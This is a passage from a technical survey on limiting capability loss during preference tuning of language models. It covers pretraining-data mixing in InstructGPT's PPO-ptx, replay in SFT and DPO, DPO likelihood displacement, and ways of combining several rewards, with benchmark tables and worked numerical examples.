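| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 168% |
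| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 69% |

Across DROP, SQuADv2 and translation combined, PPO-ptx recovered 87% of the lost points with solved examples in the prompt and 57% without them. These figures are rough because F1 and BLEU points aren't equivalent. They exclude HellaSwag, where PPO-ptx beat the pretrained model by about three points, because that gain would hide losses elsewhere. HellaSwag may have gained the most because it is scored from the probabilities the model gives to each continuation, which is close to what the added pretraining term trains.

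OpenAI reports that, in few-shot tests, mixing reduced the regressions on every dataset, and that the resulting model surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. In the table, however, the 175B model's few-shot SQuADv2 score is level with GPT-3's, although its zero-shot score lags. The table also has at least one mistake, since it gives identical scores in every column for two different summarization tests.

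The smaller models show a sharper split between the two kinds of prompt. Each cell is a recovered share:

| Test | 1.3B, few-shot | 6B, few-shot | 1.3B, zero-shot | 6B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 60% | 77% | 0% | −22% |
| SQuADv2 | 95% | 115% | 1% | −2% |
| HellaSwag | 145% | 383% | 107% | 163% |
| French to English | 62% | 65% | 55% | 53% |

The 383% figure means little because plain PPO lowered the 6B model's score by only 0.6 points. The zeros are more informative. Without solved examples in the prompt, mixing did not improve reading comprehension at 1.3B, and at 6B it left the DROP score 1.7 points lower than plain PPO did.

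The form of the answers is probably part of the explanation. If the reference answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "People aged 25 to 44 came second", the answer is right, but its F1 score is only 60% because just three of its seven words match. Solved examples show the model that it should give only the bare answer. The results for OpenAI's 175B SFT model fit this explanation. Without examples, it scored 15.8 on DROP, far below GPT-3's 27.5, but with them it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model answered by default without removing the ability. Form can't explain everything, though, because the plain PPO model was still 18 points behind on SQuADv2 when it had examples to copy. Mixing removed that loss completely.

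### What the comparison isolates

Every PPO and PPO-ptx model started from a model that OpenAI had supervised fine-tuned for two passes on contractors' answers, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The plain PPO models had therefore already had some replay, and the recovered shares measure only the benefit of mixing during reinforcement learning. Without pretraining text in either stage, the models might have lost more, and mixing it into both would then have recovered more points than the tables show.

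Some evidence suggests that the early mixing helped. When OpenAI tracked a 1.3B PPO-ptx model over a longer run, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's, whereas the 1.3B SFT model in the appendix scored 12 points below GPT-3 on few-shot SQuADv2. But that SFT model had trained on the contractors' answers 16 times instead of twice, which could explain its lower score. OpenAI also compared starting models with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining data, and 10% stood out. However, it used human ratings of the final PPO models, not benchmark scores, and those ratings didn't depend much on the percentage.

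The SFT model in the appendix isn't the one from which reinforcement learning started, so its scores are a poor baseline for the tax. But they show how much the choice of baseline can matter. The zero-shot recovered share on DROP at 175B is 15% when measured from GPT-3 and 79% when measured from that SFT model, because nearly all the loss had occurred by the end of SFT.

OpenAI used DROP and SQuADv2 to choose $\gamma$, so results on those datasets somewhat overstate the benefit of mixing. Translation and QuAC (conversational questions about a passage) are cleaner tests. At 175B, the few-shot QuAC score fell from 45.4 to 36.0 under PPO and reached 47.0 with mixing. The shares may also partly reflect different learning rates, which affect forgetting, because OpenAI chose each final model's rate by human ratings. Runs without pretraining text diverged at the higher rates OpenAI tried, whereas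 PPO-ptx was less sensitive to the rate.

Mixing in pretraining text slowed the capability loss but didn't stop it. The longer run had 512,000 episodes, twice the usual number, and OpenAI repeated it with three random seeds. Scores on both reading tests were higher than GPT-3's early in training but gradually fell to slightly below them.

### More pretraining text or a stronger KL penalty

The KL penalty is an alternative to mixing in pretraining text that is already in the objective and needs no extra data. OpenAI compared the two on the 1.3B model by varying one coefficient at a time.

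With $\gamma$ at 20 or more, the losses on DROP and SQuADv2 disappeared. Raising $\gamma$ lowered the reward on held-out prompts, but within a certain range the reading scores recovered and the reward fell only slightly. OpenAI then used $\gamma = 27.8$ at every model size. Human ratings hardly depended on the exact value.

For the other sweep, OpenAI set $\gamma$ to zero and raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. At $\beta=0.02$, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.05 of reward, and at 2.0 it loses 4.6, enough to outweigh almost any difference in quality. The reward fell sharply, and the reading scores still didn't fully recover. The sweep used the pretrained GPT-3, not the SFT model, as the reference, so the penalty pulled the model towards its original behaviour. According to the paper, both references gave similar results.

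On these two tests, then, mixing gives a better trade-off between capability and reward than the penalty does. It probably beats early stopping too. Contractors liked the PPO-ptx and plain PPO models about equally, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that users had written for the original GPT-3. If the preference gains are nearly the same, a plain PPO run stopped when it reached PPO-ptx's gain would be close to the finished plain model and would have most of its capability losses. OpenAI didn't publish benchmark scores for intermediate checkpoints of plain PPO, so nobody can check this directly.

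This result seems to conflict with *RL's Razor*, which found that a model's KL divergence on the new task predicts how much it forgets. If KL divergence alone explained forgetting, a strong enough KL penalty should have protected the reading scores. But the runs in *RL's Razor* had no replay, so nothing directly controlled what happened on old tasks, and KL divergence on the new task may have been the best available predictor of forgetting. Mixing in pretraining text provides that direct control, so a model can change a good deal on the tuning prompts and still predict French as it did before. The penalty's weak effect agrees with *Retaining by Doing*, where removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting in most cases.

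The penalty is still useful for other reasons. When training included pretraining text, human ratings were best at a $\beta$ of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2.

### What mixing costs

Mixing in pretraining text takes little computation compared with pretraining itself. At the chosen ratio, it doubled the time spent on reinforcement learning. The whole PPO-ptx run for the 175B model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of work at $10^{15}$ operations per second. If mixing accounted for half of the 60, it added less than 1% to the computation used for pretraining.

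Access to the pretraining data is a harder limit. Developers who tune someone else's model often have only its weights and may be unable to obtain the original training text. Model averaging avoids this problem because it needs only the weights from before and after tuning.

Pretraining text can also bring back behaviour that preference tuning is supposed to remove. OpenAI warned of this, and its results on TruthfulQA are the clearest case. The test consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, many of which appear in web text. An automatic scorer judged what percentage of answers were both true and informative:

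| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of PPO's gain given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 19.3 | 52.4 | 28.5 | 72% |
| 6B | 18.6 | 57.4 | 46.4 | 28% |
| 175B | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 | 13% |

At every model size, mixing reversed part of a gain from preference tuning, and in the smallest model it reversed most of it. OpenAI acknowledges that automatic scoring overstated the PPO models' gains. When people judged the answers, the 1.3B PPO-ptx model was slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. A recovered share calculated from reading and translation doesn't include these losses, and they barely affect the overall preference ratings.

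Mixing in pretraining text had no clear effect on toxicity. With an ordinary prompt, the 175B model's average toxicity score was 0.228 without mixing (PPO) and 0.234 with it (PPO-ptx). When the prompt asked for offensive language, mixing raised the 6B model's score from 0.382 to 0.512 but lowered the 175B model's from 0.427 to 0.400.

Mixing in pretraining text returned the model's score on a gender bias test almost exactly to GPT-3's, which was better than the score with PPO alone. The test measures how evenly a model splits its probability between two versions of a sentence, one with "he" and one with "she", where 1 is perfectly even. GPT-3 scored 0.735, PPO 0.618 and PPO-ptx, which adds the pretraining text, 0.737. The added term preserves the pretrained model's behavior, including unwanted behavior. OpenAI suggested filtering toxic passages out of the pretraining text or adding synthetic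 instructions to it, and left both for later work.

### The method since InstructGPT

Moonshot AI used a version of the method for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement learning objective includes an "auxiliary PTX loss" computed on "hand-selected, high-quality samples" instead of the random pretraining text OpenAI used. Moonshot wanted to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks in its reinforcement learning.

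The rest of Kimi K2's objective makes such a term more important than it was in InstructGPT. For each problem, the model writes $K$ answers, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the $K$ answers, $\tau$ is a positive constant and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the previous version of the model, which wrote them. An answer's contribution is zero once its log-probability has changed by $(r-\bar r)/\tau$. If $\tau$ were 0.5, an answer with a reward 1 above average should become $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. A larger $\tau$ keeps each step smaller. But the comparison is always with the previous version, and InstructGPT's penalty compared the model with a fixed SFT model. Small steps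 can add up to a long distance, and the PTX loss is the one part of the algorithm, as Moonshot describes it, that keeps returning to a fixed set of text.

Moonshot writes that adding the loss "substantially improves the model's generalization across a broader range of domains". The description gives no scores for a run without the loss, so readers can't check this claim or calculate how much lost capability it recovered. It also omits the loss's weight, the size of the dataset and whether the samples were plain text or worked answers. Kimi K2's reinforcement learning covered mathematics, logic puzzles, programming, instruction following, factual faithfulness and safety, and training on such a range could itself have preserved many skills. The report is good evidence that a major developer considered the method worth using in 2025, but it doesn't show how much the method contributed.

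*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which tunes models to be both helpful and safe, keeps the PTX term but has no pretraining data to put in it. It uses the supervised fine-tuning set instead:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{PTX}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ its example answer. The formula is nearly the same as OpenAI's, but it pulls the model back towards the example answers, so it should preserve the skills those answers use. If they contain no translation, it protects French translation no more than the KL penalty does. It also has no direct way to restore abilities that SFT had already weakened. A developer who reads that a model was tuned "with a PTX loss" therefore needs to know which text the loss used before expecting results like InstructGPT's.

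Another possible substitute is text that the model generates itself. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) adds a replay loss to ordinary fine-tuning, $L_{\mathrm{downstream}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{replay}}$, where $\lambda$ plays the role of $\gamma$. In one of its experiments, self-generated replay eliminated forgetting. The paper argues that a large enough model can learn new data without changing its predictions on old data, provided the loss includes the old data. That fits OpenAI's finding that reading scores could recover with little loss of reward. But the downstream task in these experiments was always next-token prediction. Self-generated text may not prevent forgetting as well when the model is trained against a reward model, because that training has no built-in stopping point. Self-generated text would also reproduce the pretrained model's misconceptions, much as web text does.

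## Mixing earlier data into supervised and direct preference tuning

Mixing is simpler outside reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning already trains on written examples, so a developer can add earlier ones to the same batches. In DPO, the developer can add an extra loss term. The methods differ mainly in what they mix in, which may be raw pretraining text, instruction data from an earlier stage, new answers written by the model or, in DPO, the preferred answers themselves. That choice largely determines which abilities the mixing protects.

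### One percent of pretraining text

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) measured how much pretraining text a tuning run needs to limit forgetting. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned each one on 12 kinds of text, including emails, computer code, court opinions and mathematics problems. Across 1,500 runs, they varied the amount of domain text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining text in the mixture from zero to 5%. From each run they took the checkpoint that best predicted held-out domain text, and they measured forgetting as the rise in its loss on pretraining text.

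Their main finding is that a mixture with only 1% pretraining text prevents the model from forgetting the pretraining set, with almost no effect on how well it learns the new domain. They also fitted a formula that predicts the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}}=\mathcal{L}^0_{\mathrm{pt}}+A\,\frac{D^{\nu}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\mu}}+E$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^0_{\mathrm{pt}}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of distinct tokens of domain text, $N$ is the number of parameters and $p$ is the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The other five symbols are positive constants, fitted separately for each domain. Forgetting shrinks with $N$ and grows with $D$, because a larger dataset takes longer to overfit, so the model trains for longer and drifts further. The constant $B$ measures how much the mixing helps, since a model tuned with a share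 $p$ of pretraining text forgets as if it were $1+Bp$ times larger. $E$ is about 0.05 in every domain. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to restarting training at a higher learning rate, which undoes some of the benefit of lowering the rate at the end of pretraining, and would do so even if the model were trained only on pretraining text.

The fitted constants show that 1% works much better in some domains than in others. For mathematics problems $B$ is 9,135, so the model forgets as if it were 92 times larger, and the middle term of the formula shrinks by 96%. For Wikipedia $B$ is 287 and the term shrinks by only half. This table gives the predicted rise in loss, in nats per token, after tuning on 30 million tokens (the published constants are rounded, so the values are approximate):

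| Domain | 41M model, no mixing | 41M model, 1% mixed in | 1.27B model, no mixing | 1.27B model, 1% mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Code | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Mixing in earlier data matters most when the new text is least like the old and the model is small. There is less to remove in the largest model, where mixing removes nearly everything except $E$.

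The 1% is a share of the tokens used in tuning, not of the pretraining corpus. Bethune and colleagues describe one run in which the model reached its best checkpoint after about 1,800 steps of 32 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, or 59 million tokens. One percent of that is about 590,000 tokens. The two smallest models, which used this batch size, were pretrained on 5.1 and 12 billion tokens, so the replayed text equals 0.012% and 0.005% of their pretraining corpora, respectively. Replaying 1% of the smaller corpus would take 51 million tokens, which is 86 times as many and nearly the length of the whole tuning run.

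Mixing in a small amount of pretraining text works only if the text is varied enough for the length of the run. When the team restricted the smallest model to a fixed pool of pretraining text, a small pool was enough for short runs. In long runs, the model trained on the same passages so many times that it began to memorize them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

These experiments did not involve preference tuning. The models learned to predict domain text, with no prompts, comparisons or reward, and forgetting was measured as a higher loss on web text. Yuan's results showed that a drop in probability does not reliably predict a drop in skill. The Apple team also stopped each run where the domain loss was lowest, and preference tuning against a reward model has no such natural stopping point. OpenAI's PPO-ptx used eight pretraining passages for every answer, so there is little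 reason to expect 1% to be enough for preference tuning.

### When replay helps the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay improved performance on the new task, even though the model spent part of its training on other data. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or code. The total number of training steps was fixed, so each step of replay during fine-tuning meant one fewer step of pretraining.

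With the best share of replay, the model predicted held-out instruction data as well as a model tuned without replay would have with 1.87 times as much instruction data. The factor was 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. Replay also helped 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Replaying general instruction data improved accuracy on a web navigation task by up to 4.5%, from a baseline of 32.9% without replay, and did better than replaying demonstrations from a different web navigation dataset. Replaying general web text while training on Basque improved accuracy on Basque reasoning questions by up to 2%.

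The benefit of replay depended on how rare the target data had been in pretraining. When the small models had already seen three quarters of the target data during pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay helps because it slightly reduces an instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning and makes the model less likely to overfit a small dataset. Bethune and colleagues also found that replay slightly lowered domain loss when domain text was scarce.

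If replay preserves old skills and also improves the new one, it beats every checkpoint that early stopping could choose from the plain run, and the developer has no trade-off to weigh. Kotha and Liang show only the improvement on the new task, because they did not measure what the models forgot. Their tests were also supervised, so the models had a definite target to imitate. The extra training time is modest for most developers. If half the fine-tuning steps are replay, the run takes twice as long.

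They also had no access to Llama's pretraining data, so they used similar public datasets. This worked, which is encouraging for developers who tune someone else's model, but it is not yet known whether substitute data protects old abilities as well as the original data does.

### Earlier instruction data, stored or synthetic

Many developers start from a released assistant and want to keep its ability to follow instructions. The natural thing to replay is the instruction data behind that ability, which the original developer has often not published. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, had the model generate a substitute:

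1. Show the base model two example tasks with answers, and have it write new ones in the same style. The fine-tuned model is worse at this, because fine-tuning on specific tasks weakens the ability to learn from examples in a prompt.
2. Discard the base model's answers and have the latest fine-tuned model answer the new prompts.
3. Group the results by similarity, and keep those nearest the centre of each group.
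4. Mix them into the data for the next task.

To see whether this protects general abilities, the team took Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant, and fine-tuned it on five tasks in turn, from question answering to translation. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's, and MMLU the percentage of correct answers:

| Training | AlpacaEval | Recovered share | MMLU | Recovered share |
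|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the five tasks | 21.1 | – | 41.0 | – |
| No replay | 8.8 | – | 34.1 | – |
| 1% of the original instruction data | 19.5 | 87% | 36.9 | 41% |
| 10% of the original instruction data | 20.1 | 92% | 36.4 | 33% |
| Synthetic instruction data | 19.7 | 89% | 37.1 | 43% |

Synthetic data did about as well as real data. All three kinds of replay restored most of the answer quality but recovered less than half of the loss on MMLU, and storing ten times as much data didn't help. Instruction data shows a model how to respond, but a few hundred or even a few thousand examples are likely to contain only a small part of what MMLU covers, so protecting that knowledge may require text that contains it.

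The method still needs a few starting examples, but they don't have to come from the original data. In a separate test on the five tasks, new examples of the same kinds of task worked almost as well, and so did a different base model. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) applies a similar idea to general instruction data, reconstructing it from the model and mixing it with new domain data.

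### Regenerated answers to old prompts

A developer who has the old prompts can replay them with either the stored answers or new ones from the model. Evidence about on-policy data suggests that training the model on its own answers should change it less. Huang and colleagues found some support for this, as keeping real prompts and replacing only the answers generally reduced forgetting.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea more thoroughly in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters on eight tasks in a fixed order, including summarizing meetings, completing code, answering science questions and simplifying German news. After each task, the current model answers prompts from the earlier tasks, once each. A scorer ranks the answers by each task's own metric, such as correctness, and the best ones are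 added to the training data for the next task. Training is otherwise ordinary SFT. With 5,000 examples per task and a replay budget of 1%, the model trains on only 50 examples from earlier tasks while learning each new one.

Forgetting here is the average number of points that the first seven tasks lost between the moment the model learned them and the end of the sequence:

| Model | No replay | Stored answers | Regenerated answers | Loss removed: stored / regenerated |
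|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 69% / 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.9 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 69% / 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 69% / 83% |

Mixing in stored answers removed more than two thirds of the capability loss, and regenerating those answers removed nearly half of what was left. Final accuracy was also two to four points higher with regenerated answers.

That advantage in accuracy disappeared with more replay. At a budget of 10%, Qwen2.5 lost 0.7 points to forgetting with regenerated answers and 1.4 with stored ones, but its final accuracy was 65.9% and 66.1%, respectively. The model trained with stored answers must have learned the tasks slightly better initially, reaching an average of about 67.3% compared with 66.5%. A developer with plenty of stored data may therefore gain little by regenerating the answers.

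The quality of the answers also matters more than their source. When the team replayed the model's lowest-scoring answers instead of its highest-scoring ones, forgetting rose to 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for stored answers. According to the paper's abstract, the method succeeds because of the on-policy data, but according to its discussion of this test, the filter is decisive. The results support a role for both, since good answers from the model led to less forgetting than good answers from the dataset, which led to less than bad answers from the model. Filtering probably also favours easy prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the others.

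A version that ranks answers by the model's own confidence needs no labels and did almost as well overall. It did worse on one set of arithmetic problems, where Qwen2.5 scored 59.6%, compared with 67.7% under the rule-based scorer. Chen and colleagues explain that the model was confident in some of its wrong answers, so the filter kept them.

They also ran the on-policy self-distillation method of Shenfeld and colleagues. It reduced forgetting further, to 1.0 points on Qwen2.5, but final accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with regenerated answers, mostly because the model learned meeting summarization poorly. Shenfeld and colleagues had found no such drop in accuracy on their own three tasks.

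Chen and colleagues measured forgetting on seven tasks, all of which were included in the replay, so the results show that replay reduces forgetting of the replayed tasks. They don't report whether the models kept abilities from before the first task. Losing those abilities is the alignment tax that a developer of a general assistant worries about.

### Why DPO can make preferred answers less likely

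A more basic problem with DPO is that it can make the preferred answers less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and trace it to similarity between the two answers.

A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying an internal state (a list of numbers summarizing the text so far) with a list of numbers for that word, and adding up the products. Suppose, to simplify, that each list has two numbers, one for how affirmative the word is and one for how emphatic. Training prefers "No" to "Never". DPO then moves the internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, −1):

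| Word | Numbers | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−2, 0) | −2 | 85% | 24% |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 1) | −4 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 | 5% | 76% |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, so the loss is lower. But "No" and "Never" are both negative words, and pushing the state away from the more negative one has pushed it towards "Yes". (The example ignores changes to the words' own numbers, which partly counteract this.)

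Razin and colleagues found the same in real models. They trained three models with DPO, each time on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Such a drop is sometimes harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as lower-case "yes". In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

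Ordinary preference data is prone to this problem. *DPO-Shift* (2025) notes that UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, pairs answers from different models to the same prompt, and these answers are often close in meaning. It also finds that preferred answers become less likely on held-out prompts as well as on the training examples.

### Adding a likelihood term

The most common repair adds the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

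$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $s_\theta$ is again the log-ratio to the reference model, $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred answer in tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. They chose $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$.

The DPO part raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's with equal force, and both pushes weaken as the gap widens. The likelihood term adds an upward push on the preferred answer that doesn't depend on the gap. For a 100-token answer, the DPO part starts with a push of $\beta/2=0.05$ in each direction, and the likelihood term adds $1/100=0.01$, for a total of 0.06 up and 0.05 down. Once $\beta$ times the gap reaches 2.2, each DPO push has shrunk to 0.01, so the total upward push is 0.02, twice the downward one. The likelihood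 term therefore has its largest relative effect later in training, when DPO alone would do little to keep the preferred answer's log-probability up.

Pang and colleagues tested the loss on Llama-2-70B-chat. The model wrote 20 or 30 solutions to each problem, and they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. These are the accuracies after one round, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH):

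| Training | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, the combination beat SFT alone by 7.9 points and DPO alone by 11.3, and running SFT before DPO was less effective than including the SFT term in the loss. On MATH, plain DPO gave no improvement, and DPO after SFT lowered the model's score below its starting point. Including the SFT term did improve the score, but SFT alone came within a point of it. On the science questions, the term added only one or two points. Further rounds of training raised the GSM8K score to 81.6%.

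Changes in the probability of the preferred solutions only partly explain these gains. On GSM8K, that probability fell under plain DPO and rose with the term. On the other two tasks, it rose slightly even without the term, so preventing a fall can't be the whole benefit there.

Later papers disagree about how much weight the term should have. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval score at 0.03, far below the 1.0 that Pang and colleagues used. This may be because their preferred answers, most of them correct solutions from the model itself, are safer to imitate than an arbitrary winning answer in a chat dataset. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is necessary when the answers come from other models. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that a weight large enough to eliminate the problem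 lets the likelihood term, which is an SFT loss, dominate the updates and increases the risk of overfitting.

Some alternatives omit the likelihood term. Razin and colleagues compute how similar the model's internal states are for the two answers in each pair, and remove the pairs where they are most similar. In their refusal experiment, this prevented the fall in refusals more effectively than adding an SFT term. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the preference loss itself, and preferred answers consistently lost less probability than under DPO.

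### What the likelihood term leaves unprotected

The likelihood term protects the preferred answers to the tuning prompts and any skills those answers use. In Yuan's experiment, the preferred answers stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the widening gap between preferred and rejected answers came from the rejected ones becoming less likely. The model still lost 30 points on routing, a task the preference data didn't cover.

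A stable probability for the preferred answers is therefore not evidence that the model has kept its other abilities. Pang and colleagues tested only the tasks they tuned on, so their results don't show how their method affects the alignment tax. A developer could instead compute the same loss on pretraining text or old instruction data, which would make it a form of replay and help protect the abilities that data covers.

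## Rewarding several objectives at once

Replay protects an ability by keeping examples of it in the training data. A developer can also reward the ability directly, so that a pleasing answer scores lower if it is wrong. Researchers use "multi-objective reward" for two different designs. In one, a reward model gives each answer separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. In the other, training combines a reward model's score with a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as running a program's tests.

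A reward model's correctness score predicts what an annotator would say, so a wrong answer that sounds confident can still score highly. Automatic checks are unaffected by tone, but they exist only for tasks with definite answers.

Neither design protects a skill that no objective measures. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), training Mistral-7B with PPO on a helpfulness reward alone raised its helpfulness score from 2.33 to 9.52 but lowered its harmlessness score from 1.78 to −11.77. The share of harmless answers fell from 69% to 39%. Training on harmlessness alone raised that share to 99% but lowered the helpfulness score to −7.21.

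### Weights and minimum levels

The simplest way to combine $K$ rewards is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,r_k(x,y),\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k=1$$

The trainer then maximizes $R$ minus the KL penalty, as it would with a single reward. Suppose answer A to a mathematics question is pleasing and wrong, with a preference score of 0.9 and a correctness score of 0. Answer B is plain and right, with scores of 0.5 and 1 (all these numbers are invented). If correctness has weight $w$, A scores $0.9(1-w)$ and B scores $0.5(1-w)+w$, so B wins only when $w$ is more than 2/7, or about 29%:

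| Weight on correctness | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The threshold depends on how much more pleasing the wrong answer is. If A's preference score were 0.6, a correctness weight of just over 9% would be enough. Many reward models have no fixed scale, and on one where A led by 4 instead of 0.4, correctness would need more than 80% of the weight. A weight that worked in one project is therefore a poor guide to the weight needed in another.

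A developer can set a minimum level instead of a weight. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, maximizes one primary objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. To limit capability loss, one could maximize preference and require average correctness to stay at or above its level before tuning, $c$:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[r_{\mathrm{pref}}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[r_{\mathrm{corr}}]\ge c$$

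One standard way to solve this adds $\lambda(r_{\mathrm{corr}}-c)$ to the preference reward. The trainer raises $\lambda$ while correctness is below $c$ and lowers it while correctness is above. Since $\lambda$ is the weight on correctness relative to preference, the method searches for a weight that the developer would otherwise have to guess. A and B tie at $\lambda = 0.4$, which is equivalent to weights of 2/7 on correctness and 5/7 on preference.

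It can also reach outcomes that a fixed weight can't. If we ignore the KL penalty, the model always gives A when the weight is below 2/7 and always gives B when it is above 2/7. With $c=0.8$, the best model gives B 80% of the time.

Minimum levels have been hard to use in practice. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. Li and colleagues describe it as more complex and less stable than ordinary preference tuning, because the trainer must adjust $\lambda$ and the model at the same time. In their test, it raised helpfulness from 2.33 to 5.02 and left harmlessness almost unchanged at 1.83. Other methods they tested did better on both. A minimum level for correctness would also hold only on average, and only for the kinds of prompt in the training set.

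### Comparing answers within a group

Much recent work on combined rewards uses GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO uses the other answers to the same prompt as the yardstick. In a group of $G$ answers, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

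Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the advantages for every prompt on the same scale.

With several rewards, it matters whether the trainer adds them before or after this normalization. Suppose a model writes four answers, a reward model scores them on its own wide scale, and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer (the numbers are again invented):

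| Answer | Preference | Correctness | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing, wrong | 5 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.21 |
| Fairly pleasing, right | 3 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| Rather dull, wrong | −3 | 0 | −0.87 | −1.73 |
| Dull, right | −5 | 1 | −1.12 | −0.21 |

When the trainer adds the raw rewards, the preference score outweighs the check, so training reinforces a wrong answer most strongly and discourages a right one most strongly. Normalizing each reward within the group before adding them gives both the same spread, and the answer that is right and fairly pleasing then scores well above the others. GDPO, a 2026 variant of GRPO, is based on this idea.

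Adding the rewards before normalizing them also discards information when both are pass-or-fail checks. In a group of two answers where one fails both checks, the advantages are −1 and 1 whether the other answer passes one check or both. Normalizing each reward separately and then adding gives −1 and 1 if that answer passes one check, and −2 and 2 if it passes both.

Normalizing each reward separately isn't neutral either, because it discards the size of the gaps between answers. If A and B from the earlier example form a group of two, each reward becomes 1 for one answer and −1 for the other, so they tie under equal weights. B would have won with raw scores and equal weights, so normalizing raises the weight that correctness must exceed for B to win from 2/7 to 1/2. And if four answers differ in preference by only a hundredth of a point, normalization stretches that difference to the same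 size as the difference between right and wrong, even though it may be noise. A developer still has to choose weights after normalizing, but they no longer depend on the reward model's arbitrary scale.

### Several scores from one reward model

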